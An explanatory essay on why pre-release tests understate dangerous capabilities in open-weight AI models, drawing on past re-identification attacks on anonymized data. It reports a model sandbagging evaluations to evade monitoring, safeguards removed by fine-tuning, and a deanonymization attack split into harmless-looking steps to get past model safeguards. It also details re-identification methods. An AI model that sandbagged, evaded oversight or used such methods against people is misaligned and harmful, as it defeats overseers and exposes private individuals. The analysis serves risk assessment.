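# Why pre-release testing underestimates what attackers later extract from released AI models

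## What tests before release measure, and why published weights cannot be recalled

Developers of large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software or guiding someone through work with a pathogen. Many set a capability threshold for each danger, which is the level of ability at which they say release needs stronger protection or should not happen. The tests can underestimate these abilities, because people who work on a model later often get more out of it than the testers did. An underestimate matters more when a company has put the model itself online for download, because the company can no longer correct the mistake as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. People who download the model have years to work on it, with methods and hardware that the testers did not have.

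### Weights and what people add to them

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. The model learns these values from examples during training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output, according to a 2024 report on open models by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most open-weight models are not "open source" in the usual sense, because their developers don't release the training data and training code (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

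Troubleshooting laboratory work is one of the skills that developers test most carefully in a model. A biologist might ask, for example, why a published protocol for copying a stretch of DNA produced nothing. Nearly all such requests are harmless, but OpenAI explains the reason for testing in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model). The company suspects that hands-on laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is a main bottleneck for novices who want to create known biological threats.

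One of OpenAI's tests comes close to the biologist's question. Each of its 108 items is based on a common published protocol with a serious error inserted. The model reads what happened when someone followed the faulty protocol and has to say how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also answered the questions. OpenAI set its warning threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, 54%. The best GPT-5.6 model scored 43.5%.

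That 43.5% reflects both the weights and the setup the testers used. A different user could tell the model to list every step that might have failed before it settles on one, or collect twenty answers and keep the best. The user could also let the model reason for longer, which takes more inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. A scaffold, meaning software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps, would let it look up a reagent, calculate a concentration, check its draft answer and start again. These methods all leave the weights unchanged, but a user could also alter the weights by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, here perhaps on a few thousand solved laboratory problems. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch.

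Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists most of the same techniques, and cites research in which they improved performance about as much as increasing training compute five to twenty times would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers get from a model and the performance someone else can get from it, now or later.

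### Refusals and wrong answers

Suppose a model is tested on 100 laboratory questions. It answers 45 correctly and 35 wrongly, and it declines the other 20 because they mention a pathogen. Its score is 45%, lowered by both errors and refusals, which have unrelated causes.

The 20 refusals reflect willingness. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. To get around this, testers can use a version of the model without the refusal training or change how they count refusals. OpenAI did the second on a set of 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It reported both the ordinary score and a score that counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success. On the second score, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 84.1%, above the expert line of 80%. The same rule would raise the imaginary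 model's score from 45% to 65%. This probably overstates the model's ability a little, since some of those 20 answers would have been wrong, but in a safety test it is better to overestimate ability than to underestimate it.

The 35 wrong answers reflect the model's ability, so a different counting rule would not help. Some of the correct answers may be beyond what anyone could get from these weights. The model would have got others right with a search tool, a longer run or some fine-tuning. The test results do not distinguish between these two kinds of wrong answer.

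*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities, gives separate scores for a model's knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and the harmfulness of its answers. According to the paper, none of these scores can replace the others, and knowledge alone overstates the risk because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. But anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, so for an open-weight model the knowledge score is much closer to the real risk.

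A model might also deliberately underperform on a test without refusing anything, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on tests undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitoring. This is not evidence that the model does so unprompted, but it gives testers less assurance that they would notice if it did. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability therefore has to assume that it cooperated with the test.

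### The score as a lower bound

A little notation makes the general point exact. Let s(e) be the score that a fixed set of weights reaches under elicitation method e. The testers try a set of methods T and report the best result. Attackers have a set of methods A. If the attackers can repeat whatever the testers did, then T is contained in A, and

max of s(e) over A ≥ max of s(e) over T.

An attacker's best method can match the score measured in testing and may exceed it. Testers stop adding methods when testing ends, but attackers gain new ones each time someone publishes a better scaffold or a useful set of training examples.

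The inequality concerns what the weights allow, so an attacker with little skill or money may still do worse than the testers. It also applies only to the tasks tested. A model trained on the test questions can score above its real ability, and a score based on few questions may partly reflect luck. Doing well on written questions about protocols is also quite different from succeeding in the laboratory. Within these limits, developers accept that the inequality applies to their own tests. OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 card that its evaluations "represent a lower bound", and that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more capability.

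Better testing reveals more of what a model can do, but the results remain a lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) attributes this to the lack of a principled way to tell whether testers have found all of a model's capabilities. Its main example is Project Naptime, a scaffold that Google researchers built for finding software flaws. With Naptime, a model that had previously done poorly could exploit 71% of a set of vulnerabilities on the first attempt, and all of them when given several attempts. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, put the improvement on that benchmark at up to twentyfold. A twentyfold gain implies a starting score of 5% or less, so a developer who had seen only that score would have concluded that the model was close to useless for this kind of hacking.

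If a claim about a model's ability leaves out how that ability was elicited, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) treats it as a claim about a testing configuration. The paper reports an audit of academic papers that evaluate language models. Among the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

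Test results also depend on which questions are asked. GPT-5.6 scored below the expert level on the faulty-protocol test, but its strongest version scored 55.5% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, on which 36 virologists had averaged 22.1%. The AI Security Institute had already reported in December 2025 that models outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. GPT-5.6 exceeded the expert level on three of OpenAI's four laboratory tests, and as a precaution OpenAI put the whole GPT-5.6 family in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful ability.

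### Hosted models and published weights

An underestimate does less damage while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because every request passes through the developer's systems. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers alongside the model, monitors its tool use, and can make it refuse more readily for users the company has flagged as high-risk. If someone finds a scaffold that turns the troubleshooting model into a competent guide to dangerous laboratory work, the developer may notice and can then block the requests, close the account, retrain the model or take it offline.

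Providers sometimes withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which outside evaluators found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The paper notes that OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it was an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

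The provider's tools all fail on a downloaded copy. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and the user can leave them off. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work onerous. The developer sees none of the requests. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people with bad intentions have good reason to keep the old one.

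Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse. This does not stop a motivated person, who needs only one surviving copy. The NTIA mentions Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party could control it. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2026 that publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

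Hosted models share some of the risks of published ones. People use cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get harmful answers from hosted models. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which lets customers alter a model without seeing its weights. Thieves could take a closed model's weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no publicly confirmed case was known as of December 2025. Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers can study the model directly, small teams can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone. These benefits depend on the freedom to copy the model, change it and use it unobserved, and attackers need the same freedom.

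### How much elicitation a test should include

If a developer cannot respond to new elicitation methods after publishing a model, its testers have to allow for them beforehand. Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from very capable systems, say testers should measure the score a model reaches with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. They want the tests run on models without safeguards suppressing their abilities, because fine-tuning easily removes safeguards from a published or stolen model. They also warn that a developer that does too little elicitation may find out, when someone later develops a new technique, that it released the model with too little protection.

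They then concede that the target is not fixed. There will always be another way to improve the model's performance, so they see "no clear boundary" at which testers could stop. A cautious rule would be for testers to put in more effort than the attacker, adjusted for quality. They think this rule is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go to other safety work, and they leave open how much effort is right.

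The limits of pre-release testing matter less for a hosted model, because its provider can test again when a new technique appears and only has to keep pace with current users. Once the weights are public, testers would have to match the most capable attacker who will ever hold a copy, who may be working five years later with cheaper chips and better scaffolds. No test can include that person's effort. A developer can leave a safety margin below the threshold, but choosing its size requires some idea of how far later attackers tend to get, and powerful open-weight models have not existed long enough to provide much evidence.

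### De-identified data

Hospitals, statistical offices and companies that release records about people for research have faced this problem for longer than AI developers. Before release, they de-identify the records by removing names and addresses and blurring details that point to particular people, for instance by replacing a date of birth with an age band. To re-identify a record, meaning to work out whose it is, an attacker usually needs auxiliary data, which is outside information to combine with the released file. For example, a hospital record with no name might show that a woman in her fifties from a small town was admitted with a broken hip on a certain day in March, and a local newspaper's report of the accident could supply her name.

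The publisher of a de-identified file can judge it only against the attacks and auxiliary data the publisher knows about. After release, copies circulate and outside information about the same people keeps accumulating. A failure to re-identify anyone has the same weakness as a low score on a capability test, since it shows only what one team managed with what it had at the time. Researchers have attacked de-identified releases for decades, and some of the releases they broke, such as the film ratings Netflix published in 2006, had looked safe to their publishers.

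## How de-identified data releases were broken

The best-known failures of de-identification happened between 1997 and 2014. They show in detail what each publisher assumed, which attack proved the assumption wrong and how soon the attack came. These cases became famous because the attacks worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such releases fail.

### Governor Weld's hospital record

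In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, kept records on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical visit. The commission removed names and other direct identifiers but kept each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code (the US postal code). Latanya Sweeney recounts in *k-anonymity* (2002) that the commission believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Governor William Weld assured the public that deleting the identifiers had protected patients, according to the law professor Paul Ohm, whose account appears in Barth-Jones (2012), *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*.

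Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, looked for the governor's record. Weld lived in Cambridge, and for twenty dollars she bought the city's voter list, which gave every voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. A record in the insurance file with the same birth date, sex and ZIP code was therefore very probably his, and it contained diagnoses and prescriptions.

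Most of his neighbours were just as exposed. In *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality* (1997), Sweeney counted how many of the 54,805 people on the list had a unique combination of details. Birth date alone singled out 12% of them, birth date and sex 29%, birth date and five-digit ZIP code 69%, and birth date and nine-digit ZIP code 97%. So many people were unique because seventy years of birth dates, two sexes and the city's seven ZIP codes make more than 350,000 possible combinations, several times the number of voters.

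Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, disputes that the voter list proved anything about Weld. The list covered only about 55% of the city's residents, and an unlisted man might have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. From census figures of 150 to 174 men of Weld's age in that ZIP code, Barth-Jones puts the chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday at 62% to 66%. That estimate looks too low, because it includes the registered men, whom the list had already ruled out. If about 35% of the 174 were unlisted, the same share as among all the city's adults, the chance that none of those 61 men shared the birthday is (364/365)^61, or about 85%.

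His other objection, that Weld was unusually easy to identify, is stronger. Weld collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996. Television stations showed the film repeatedly, and newspapers reported his hospital, his tests, his diagnosis of influenza and his discharge the next day. Anyone with the insurance file could have found his record from the news alone. An ordinary patient would have been much harder to find, so the case is a poor guide to the typical risk. But the governor's assurance failed by either route, and both used information that was already public.

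US health privacy rules in force since 2003 fixed this weakness. Their standard method lets a publisher release only the year from a birth date and the first three digits of a ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that under these limits, 7,299 other people would have had the same details as Weld.

### AOL's search logs

In the summer of 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' web searches for academic research. The notes that came with the file, AOL's *500k User Session Collection* (2006), describe about 20 million queries by 657,426 users between March and May of that year, with the time of each query and the site the user clicked on. AOL had replaced each account name with what the notes call "an anonymous user ID number". All of one person's searches carried the same number, which let researchers study how people rephrase a failed query.

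The World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006) date AOL's release of search data to about 31 July. Few people noticed until bloggers found the file the following weekend, according to MediaPost's *AOL Search Data Released* (2006). AOL took it down by Sunday night, but others had already posted copies. The next day a spokesman apologised in a statement reproduced in Arrington's *AOL* (2006). He said that nobody had vetted the release properly, and that AOL had linked no personal details to the accounts, although the queries themselves could contain some.

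On 9 August two New York Times reporters identified AOL user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how they traced her through her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a particular housing development and several people called Arnold. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she confirmed that they were hers. The reporters needed no statistics and found her by reading one user's queries together. Her queries were enough to identify her, although AOL had treated only the account name as identifying.

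A stranger who identified her correctly could also have drawn false conclusions about her health from the log, because she had searched for hand tremors, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine on behalf of worried friends. Asked about her case, the AOL spokesman said there was not much the company could do.

### The Netflix Prize ratings

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. It gave contestants 100,480,507 dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers. Netflix told people who asked about privacy that even someone who knew all their own ratings and dates probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the file, because it held less than a tenth of the company's data and Netflix had altered some of it.

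Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found neither reason convincing. Netflix had about four million subscribers at the end of 2005, so the file covered nearly an eighth of them. The researchers also asked acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of these people in the file. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one person, and at most 5 of 229 for the other. Heavier changes would have made the data less useful for the contest.

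Their attack starts from a few facts about one person, such as a colleague's remarks about films over lunch. The attacker writes down each film, a guess at the rating and a rough date. The facts may be imprecise and some may be wrong. The algorithm then compares them with every record in the file and gives each record a score:

score = sum over the known films of w × (e^(−difference in stars/1.5) + e^(−difference in days/30))

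An exact rating adds 1 inside the bracket, and a rating one star out adds 0.51. A date 30 days out adds 0.37. A film missing from the record adds nothing. (The formula as printed in the paper lacks the minus signs and the absolute values, without which larger errors could raise the score.)

The weight w is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so films with fewer ratings count for more. Knowing that someone watched a blockbuster barely narrows the search, because hundreds of thousands of people may have seen it, while knowing that they watched an obscure documentary narrows it to a few hundred people or fewer.

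The algorithm reports the highest-scoring record as a match only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. If several records fit about equally well, it reports no match.

The following example uses three records and invented ratings. The logarithms are to base 10, so films A and B have a weight of 0.2 each and film C has a weight of 0.5. (A different base would multiply every score by the same number and change nothing else.)

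| | Film A (100,000 raters) | Film B (100,000 raters) | Film C (100 raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's notes | 4 stars, 10 March | 3 stars, 1 April | 5 stars, 20 April | |
| Record 1 | 4 stars, 10 March | 3 stars, 1 April | not rated | 0.80 |
| Record 2 | 5 stars, 25 March | 3 stars, 16 April | 5 stars, 23 April | 1.50 |
| Record 3 | 4 stars, 13 March | 2 stars, 4 April | not rated | 0.66 |

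Record 1 matches the notes exactly on both popular films and scores 0.2 × 2 for each. Record 2 is the colleague's. Its dates for films A and B are 15 days off and one of its ratings is wrong, so those films add only 0.22 and 0.32. Film C adds 0.95. The standard deviation of the three scores is 0.37, so Record 2's lead of 0.70 is about 1.9 standard deviations, and the algorithm accepts it as the match.

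If all three films had equal weights, Record 2 would still come first, but its lead would shrink to 1.2 standard deviations and the algorithm would report no match. If the attacker had not known about film C, Record 1 would have come first with a lead of 1.3 standard deviations, and the acceptance rule would have prevented a false identification. In the real file, the standard deviation covers nearly half a million records, most of which barely fit the notes, so a true match can stand out much more than in this example.

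A short calculation shows why so few facts are enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a version of it for a simpler form of their algorithm. Suppose a wrong record agrees with any one of the attacker's facts with probability at most q, independently of the others. It then agrees with all m facts with probability at most q^m. Among N records, the expected number of wrong ones that agree with everything is at most N × q^m. To bring that number down to ε, the attacker needs

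m ≥ log(N/ε) / log(1/q).

For 480,189 records, with q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, eight facts are enough. A file ten times as large would require only one more. This value of q is invented, but real values are low because people's choices of film vary so much. Most subscribers had no close counterpart in the file, even when the researchers compared only which films people had rated, not the scores or dates.

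The paper's success rates come from simulations in which the researchers took facts from a subscriber's record, added errors to them and ran the search. With eight ratings, two of which could be quite wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days, they could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates off by up to 3 days, they could single out 68%. For the other 32%, the search narrowed the candidates from about half a million (19 bits of missing information) to the equivalent of eight equally likely ones (about 3 bits). Without any dates, the researchers could identify 84% of subscribers if the attacker knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most rated. Ninety per cent of subscribers had rated at least five such films.

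The small sample Netflix had pointed to also meant that the best match might be a stranger who resembled a target missing from the file. To check, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the search again. The algorithm usually found no match, which was correct.

These figures assume that the attacker already has the facts. To test the attack with real outside data, the researchers searched the Netflix file for a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people rate films publicly, and found two. One match scored 28 standard deviations above the next-best candidate and the other 15, while for nearly all the other users the lead was no more than 2. Nobody confirmed the two identities independently, but leads of that size are very unlikely to be chance. For one of these users, the private Netflix ratings suggested political and religious views that his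 public ratings did not reveal. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to estimate how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

A first version of the paper appeared in October 2006, less than a month after the release. The version described here is from February 2008.

### Pooled genetic statistics and anonymous genomes

To find the causes of a disease, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds or thousands of patients with that of other people. They record how common each variant, or allele, is in each group at several hundred thousand positions in the genome. These frequencies looked safe to share because they contain no individual's record. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that a person could be identified from such pooled data, and reported that researchers in both forensics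 and human genetics had assumed this was impossible.

Their method tests whether a particular person is in the pool. At each position j, let Y be the frequency of an allele in that person's own DNA, which can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Let M be its frequency in the pool and P its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The test computes

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. Suppose the frequency is 0.30 in the reference population and 0.31 in the pool, and the person has two copies of the allele. Then D is 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01. A difference this small could easily be chance, so the test combines all s positions:

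T = average of D / (standard deviation of D / √s).

If the person is not in the pool, T should be close to zero. If the average is 0.0005 and the standard deviation is 0.05 (again, invented numbers), T is only 0.2 with 500 positions. With 500,000 positions, about the number on the chips used in the study, T is 7, far too large to be due to chance.

Homer and colleagues tested this on mixtures they had made from the DNA of two to more than 200 people, and detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. The attacker needs a DNA profile of the target and learns only whether that person was in the group, but this reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the group has the same disease.

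Five years later, a different method linked names to complete genomes. Research projects such as the 1000 Genomes Project, an international catalogue of human genetic variation, had often published DNA sequences without names. In *Identifying personal genomes by surname inference*, Gymrek and colleagues (2013) used the fact that in many families the surname and the Y chromosome pass from father to son. They read a set of repeated sequences on the Y chromosome from each published genome and looked for the same pattern in public genealogy databases, where hobbyists post their results with their surnames. A match suggested a surname, and the man's age and home state, which often accompany research data, then narrowed the search to a person.

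According to Scientific American, the researchers selected 32 men's genomes from the project and identified 50 people using a computer and an internet connection. The total exceeds 32 because a man's family tree could also expose relatives whose DNA was in public research collections. Alzforum's *Research and Recreational Genetics Collide to Breach Privacy* describes how they tested how often the surname step works: they took the Y-chromosome data of about 900 men from one genealogy database and searched for them in two others. A later article, *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service*, reports the resulting estimate that the step works for 10% to 14% of white men in the United States. The attack did not work on other men, and it could identify women only through a male relative.

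### New York taxi trips

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of 2013 taxi trips in response to a freedom-of-information request, and the requester wrote about the data online in March 2014. To hide the identities of cabs and drivers, the commission had put each licence number through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed-length code. The formula can't be reversed, but the same input always gives the same code, so anyone who can list all the possible licence numbers can hash each one and find which number produced each code in the data.

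Licence numbers follow a fixed format, so few values are possible. Even a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and a computer that hashes a million per second can try them all in 17 minutes. In June 2014 a software engineer, Vijay Pandurangan, showed that anyone could identify the driver for each trip in the file with less than two hours' work. The results would also reveal drivers' incomes and suggest where they lived. *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (Narayanan, Huey and Felten, 2015) points out that security specialists had warned since 2008 that simple hashing does not hide data of this kind.

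The file contained no information about passengers as such, but it gave the exact place and time each trip began and ended. In September 2014 another analyst, Anthony Tockar, showed that someone who had seen a person get into a cab could look up where the cab went. Someone could also start from a strip club or a religious centre and see which home addresses its visitors regularly travelled to. Better hashing would have protected the drivers but not the passengers.

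### Old methods and new ones

Some of these attacks used methods that were already published when the data was released. The data publishers could have found the weakness beforehand by trying those methods, so these cases are evidence of poor testing, not of attacks improving after a release.

The taxi release is the clearest example. Weld's case is another, as is AOL's file, where people could be identified just by reading it. Statisticians had been publishing methods for linking records since at least 1959, and Sweeney's 1997 paper mentions an existing US Social Security Administration rule requiring every combination of characteristics in a published file to match at least five people. A file with full birth dates and ZIP codes would have failed that rule.

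The Netflix attack was partly new. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, write that its central idea, that several ordinary facts together can identify a person, was at least 60 years old. Earlier work had applied it mainly to details such as age and address. The standard defence, k-anonymity, makes each record identical to at least k − 1 others on the fields that outsiders might know. This works only if the publisher knows which fields those are, an assumption Sweeney states explicitly. The assumption fails for film ratings, because a different handful of films could identify each subscriber. One earlier paper had matched people's forum posts to their film ratings, but its method used an average of 29 films per person and did not tolerate mistakes.

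The membership test of Homer and colleagues is the clearest case of a new method, since it overturned an assumption shared by two research fields. Surname inference had more precedent. *Father figures*, an article from 2011, describes an earlier proposal to predict a suspect's surname from Y-chromosome markers found at a crime scene, and notes that genealogy companies already had public databases with tens of thousands of entries. Alzforum reports that researchers had suspected a danger to genetic research data by 2008 and 2009. Gymrek and colleagues then built a working attack and measured how well it performed.

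"Attacks only get better with time," Narayanan and Shmatikov write. The membership test supports this claim, and the Netflix attack and surname inference support it less strongly. A new method does not always need new resources. Everything the Netflix attack needed, including IMDb, existed on the day of the release, so a good statistician at the company could have found the attack first. Surname inference depended more on time, because it became more powerful with every profile that hobbyists added to a genealogy database. Similarly, testers of AI models can try published elicitation methods but not ones that nobody has invented yet.

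The delays in the table run to the first public break. The first actual break may have come earlier, because people with bad motives rarely announce their successes. The delays also leave out later attacks on the same data, such as those on the Netflix and AOL files in 2026.

| Release | Date of release | What broke it | First public break | Delay | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts insurance records | After May 1996 (the date of Weld's hospital stay) | Matching birth date, sex and ZIP code to a voter list | 1997 | Under 20 months | Old |
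| AOL search logs | About 31 July 2006 | Reading one user's queries together | 9 August 2006 | About 9 days | Old |
| Netflix Prize ratings | 2 October 2006 | Weighted matching that tolerates errors | October 2006 | Under a month | Partly new |
| Pooled genetic statistics | Various dates | Membership test over hundreds of thousands of positions | August 2008 | No single figure | New |
| 1000 Genomes Project sequences | From 2008 | Surname inference from the Y chromosome | January 2013 | Up to 5 years | Partly new |
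| New York taxi trips: drivers | March 2014 | Hashing every possible licence number | June 2014 | 3 months | Old |
| New York taxi trips: passengers | March 2014 | Matching known places and times to trips | September 2014 | 6 months | Old |

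## Why data already released became easier to attack

The Netflix and AOL files have not changed since 2006, yet in 2026 researchers identified people in both with far less effort than the original attacks took. When an unchanged file becomes easier to attack, the cause lies outside the file. Attackers may have more auxiliary data, better methods, or cheaper labour and computation, or more people may be trying. These causes often act together, so it takes care to tell which one was responsible.

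### Better methods: the Netflix and AOL files

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the 2008 Netflix attack with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random from the Netflix file. For each target, they copied two, four, six or eight ratings, then changed about half the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. They gave these altered ratings and dates, along with the 1,000 records, to both the 2008 algorithm and agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The agents could write and run code but could not search the web. The researchers instructed them in plain language to compare films, ratings, dates and overall patterns.

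| Ratings known to the attacker | 2008 method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The figures give the share of targets matched correctly, averaged for the agents over three samples of subscribers. The 2008 method has a range because the researchers tested two limits on how many days off a date could be. With six or eight ratings, every method came close to the maximum. With two, GPT-5 did much better than the 2008 method and Claude 4.5 did slightly worse, with results that varied widely between samples. Ko and colleagues read the failed runs and found that Claude often left several candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used weak clues, such as how close the dates were, to choose between them.

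Both sides had identical data, so GPT-5's lead must come from its method. Part of that lead may come from guessing more often, since the 2008 algorithm rejects doubtful matches and this test counts an abstention as a failure. The pool was also 480 times smaller than the full file, so the attacker needed about 2.7 fewer facts by the earlier formula with q = 0.1. The researchers took their notes from the file itself, so nobody had to find out what a real person had watched.

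Even where the agents performed only as well as the old method, they worked from a few sentences of instructions, without a specialist to design the matching.

For the AOL logs, Ko and colleagues first removed histories in which people had searched for their own names or otherwise identified themselves. They then selected 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to an agent built on Google's Gemini that could search the web. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm by checking the searches against public evidence. The researchers had picked histories rich in clues, so this success rate does not apply to the whole file. The agent could also search many more public records than were online in 2006, so the AOL test, unlike the Netflix test, does not isolate the effect of better methods.

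### Cheaper labour and computation

A patient investigator could always have identified some of the people who post under pseudonyms on discussion sites. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how cheaply language models can do the same work. The test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers already knew who they were. A model summarised each user's posts, leaving out names, account names and links. An agent then searched the web for the person the summary described.

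The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It misidentified 25 and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other users better than the rate of correct ones. Precision would still fall if fewer people were identifiable. If the agent correctly identified only 10% of ordinary users and still misidentified 7%, about four in ten of the names it gave would be wrong.

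They argue that the models changed the cost of identifying people more than the ability to do it, because the models use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice. At a 67% success rate, $1 to $4 per attempt comes to between $1.50 and $6 per correct identification. If an investigator needs three hours at $50 an hour, each attempt costs $150, and only a few people are worth pursuing, such as a suspect or a celebrity. At $6, a stalker or a fraudster can afford to try almost anyone. The risk to an ordinary user has therefore risen a great deal, even though an investigator could have identified the same user years earlier.

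At a large enough scale, lower cost gives attackers a new ability. In a second test, the researchers searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, too many for an investigator to read. One model turned each person's text into a short profile, and software picked the 100 accounts closest in meaning. Other models then chose the best candidate and gave a confidence rating. At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the accounts. An adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%, but it was at a disadvantage because it needs structured data, so the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes.

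In the same test, more computation alone made the attack more effective. At that precision, the attack found 36.0% of the accounts when the final model used little reasoning and 45.1% when the same model used more reasoning on the same data.

### More people trying

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes an attack on these interviews that was reported to Anthropic on 5 December. Li selected the 24 scientists' interviews that discussed a published work and had an agent search for each publication. The agent found the right one for six interviews, each of which took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The models' safeguards did not prevent this because Li split the job into steps that looked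 harmless.

Two more teams soon tried to identify people from the same interviews. Ko and colleagues confirmed six identities. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews and judged that they had identified nine scientists correctly. None of the teams published names, so the overlap is unknown. If all their matches are right, the teams identified between 9 and 21 people in total.

Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the interviews, at least temporarily. The company answered that participants had consented to publication of the transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviews were still online in January 2026. Li expects the risk to grow as the scientists' unfinished work is published. For one interview, the agent found earlier papers by nearly the same group of authors, but the project was probably still under review, and its publication would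 supply the missing auxiliary data.

A simple formula shows why the number of attackers matters. If each of k attackers independently has a probability p of breaking a release, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 5%, a single attacker will probably fail, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attackers succeeds. The true figure is lower because attackers copy each other's methods and tend to fail on the same files. Cheap tools increase k by letting people without special training attempt attacks. Even before such tools existed, some attackers were not experts. Narayanan and colleagues mention an undergraduate class project that identified 35% of the victims in a de-identified file of Chicago murders by matching it to a public index of deaths.

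### From a theorem to the US census

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that published counts can reveal individual people's answers. Statistical offices had long treated tables of counts as safer than individual records, because a count describes a group. Suppose each of n people has given a secret yes-or-no answer, and an agency publishes the number of yeses in many different subgroups. Each count is an equation about the secret answers. An attacker who has enough counts can recover nearly everyone's answer unless the agency adds errors of roughly √n or more to the counts, which is about 100 for 10,000 people.

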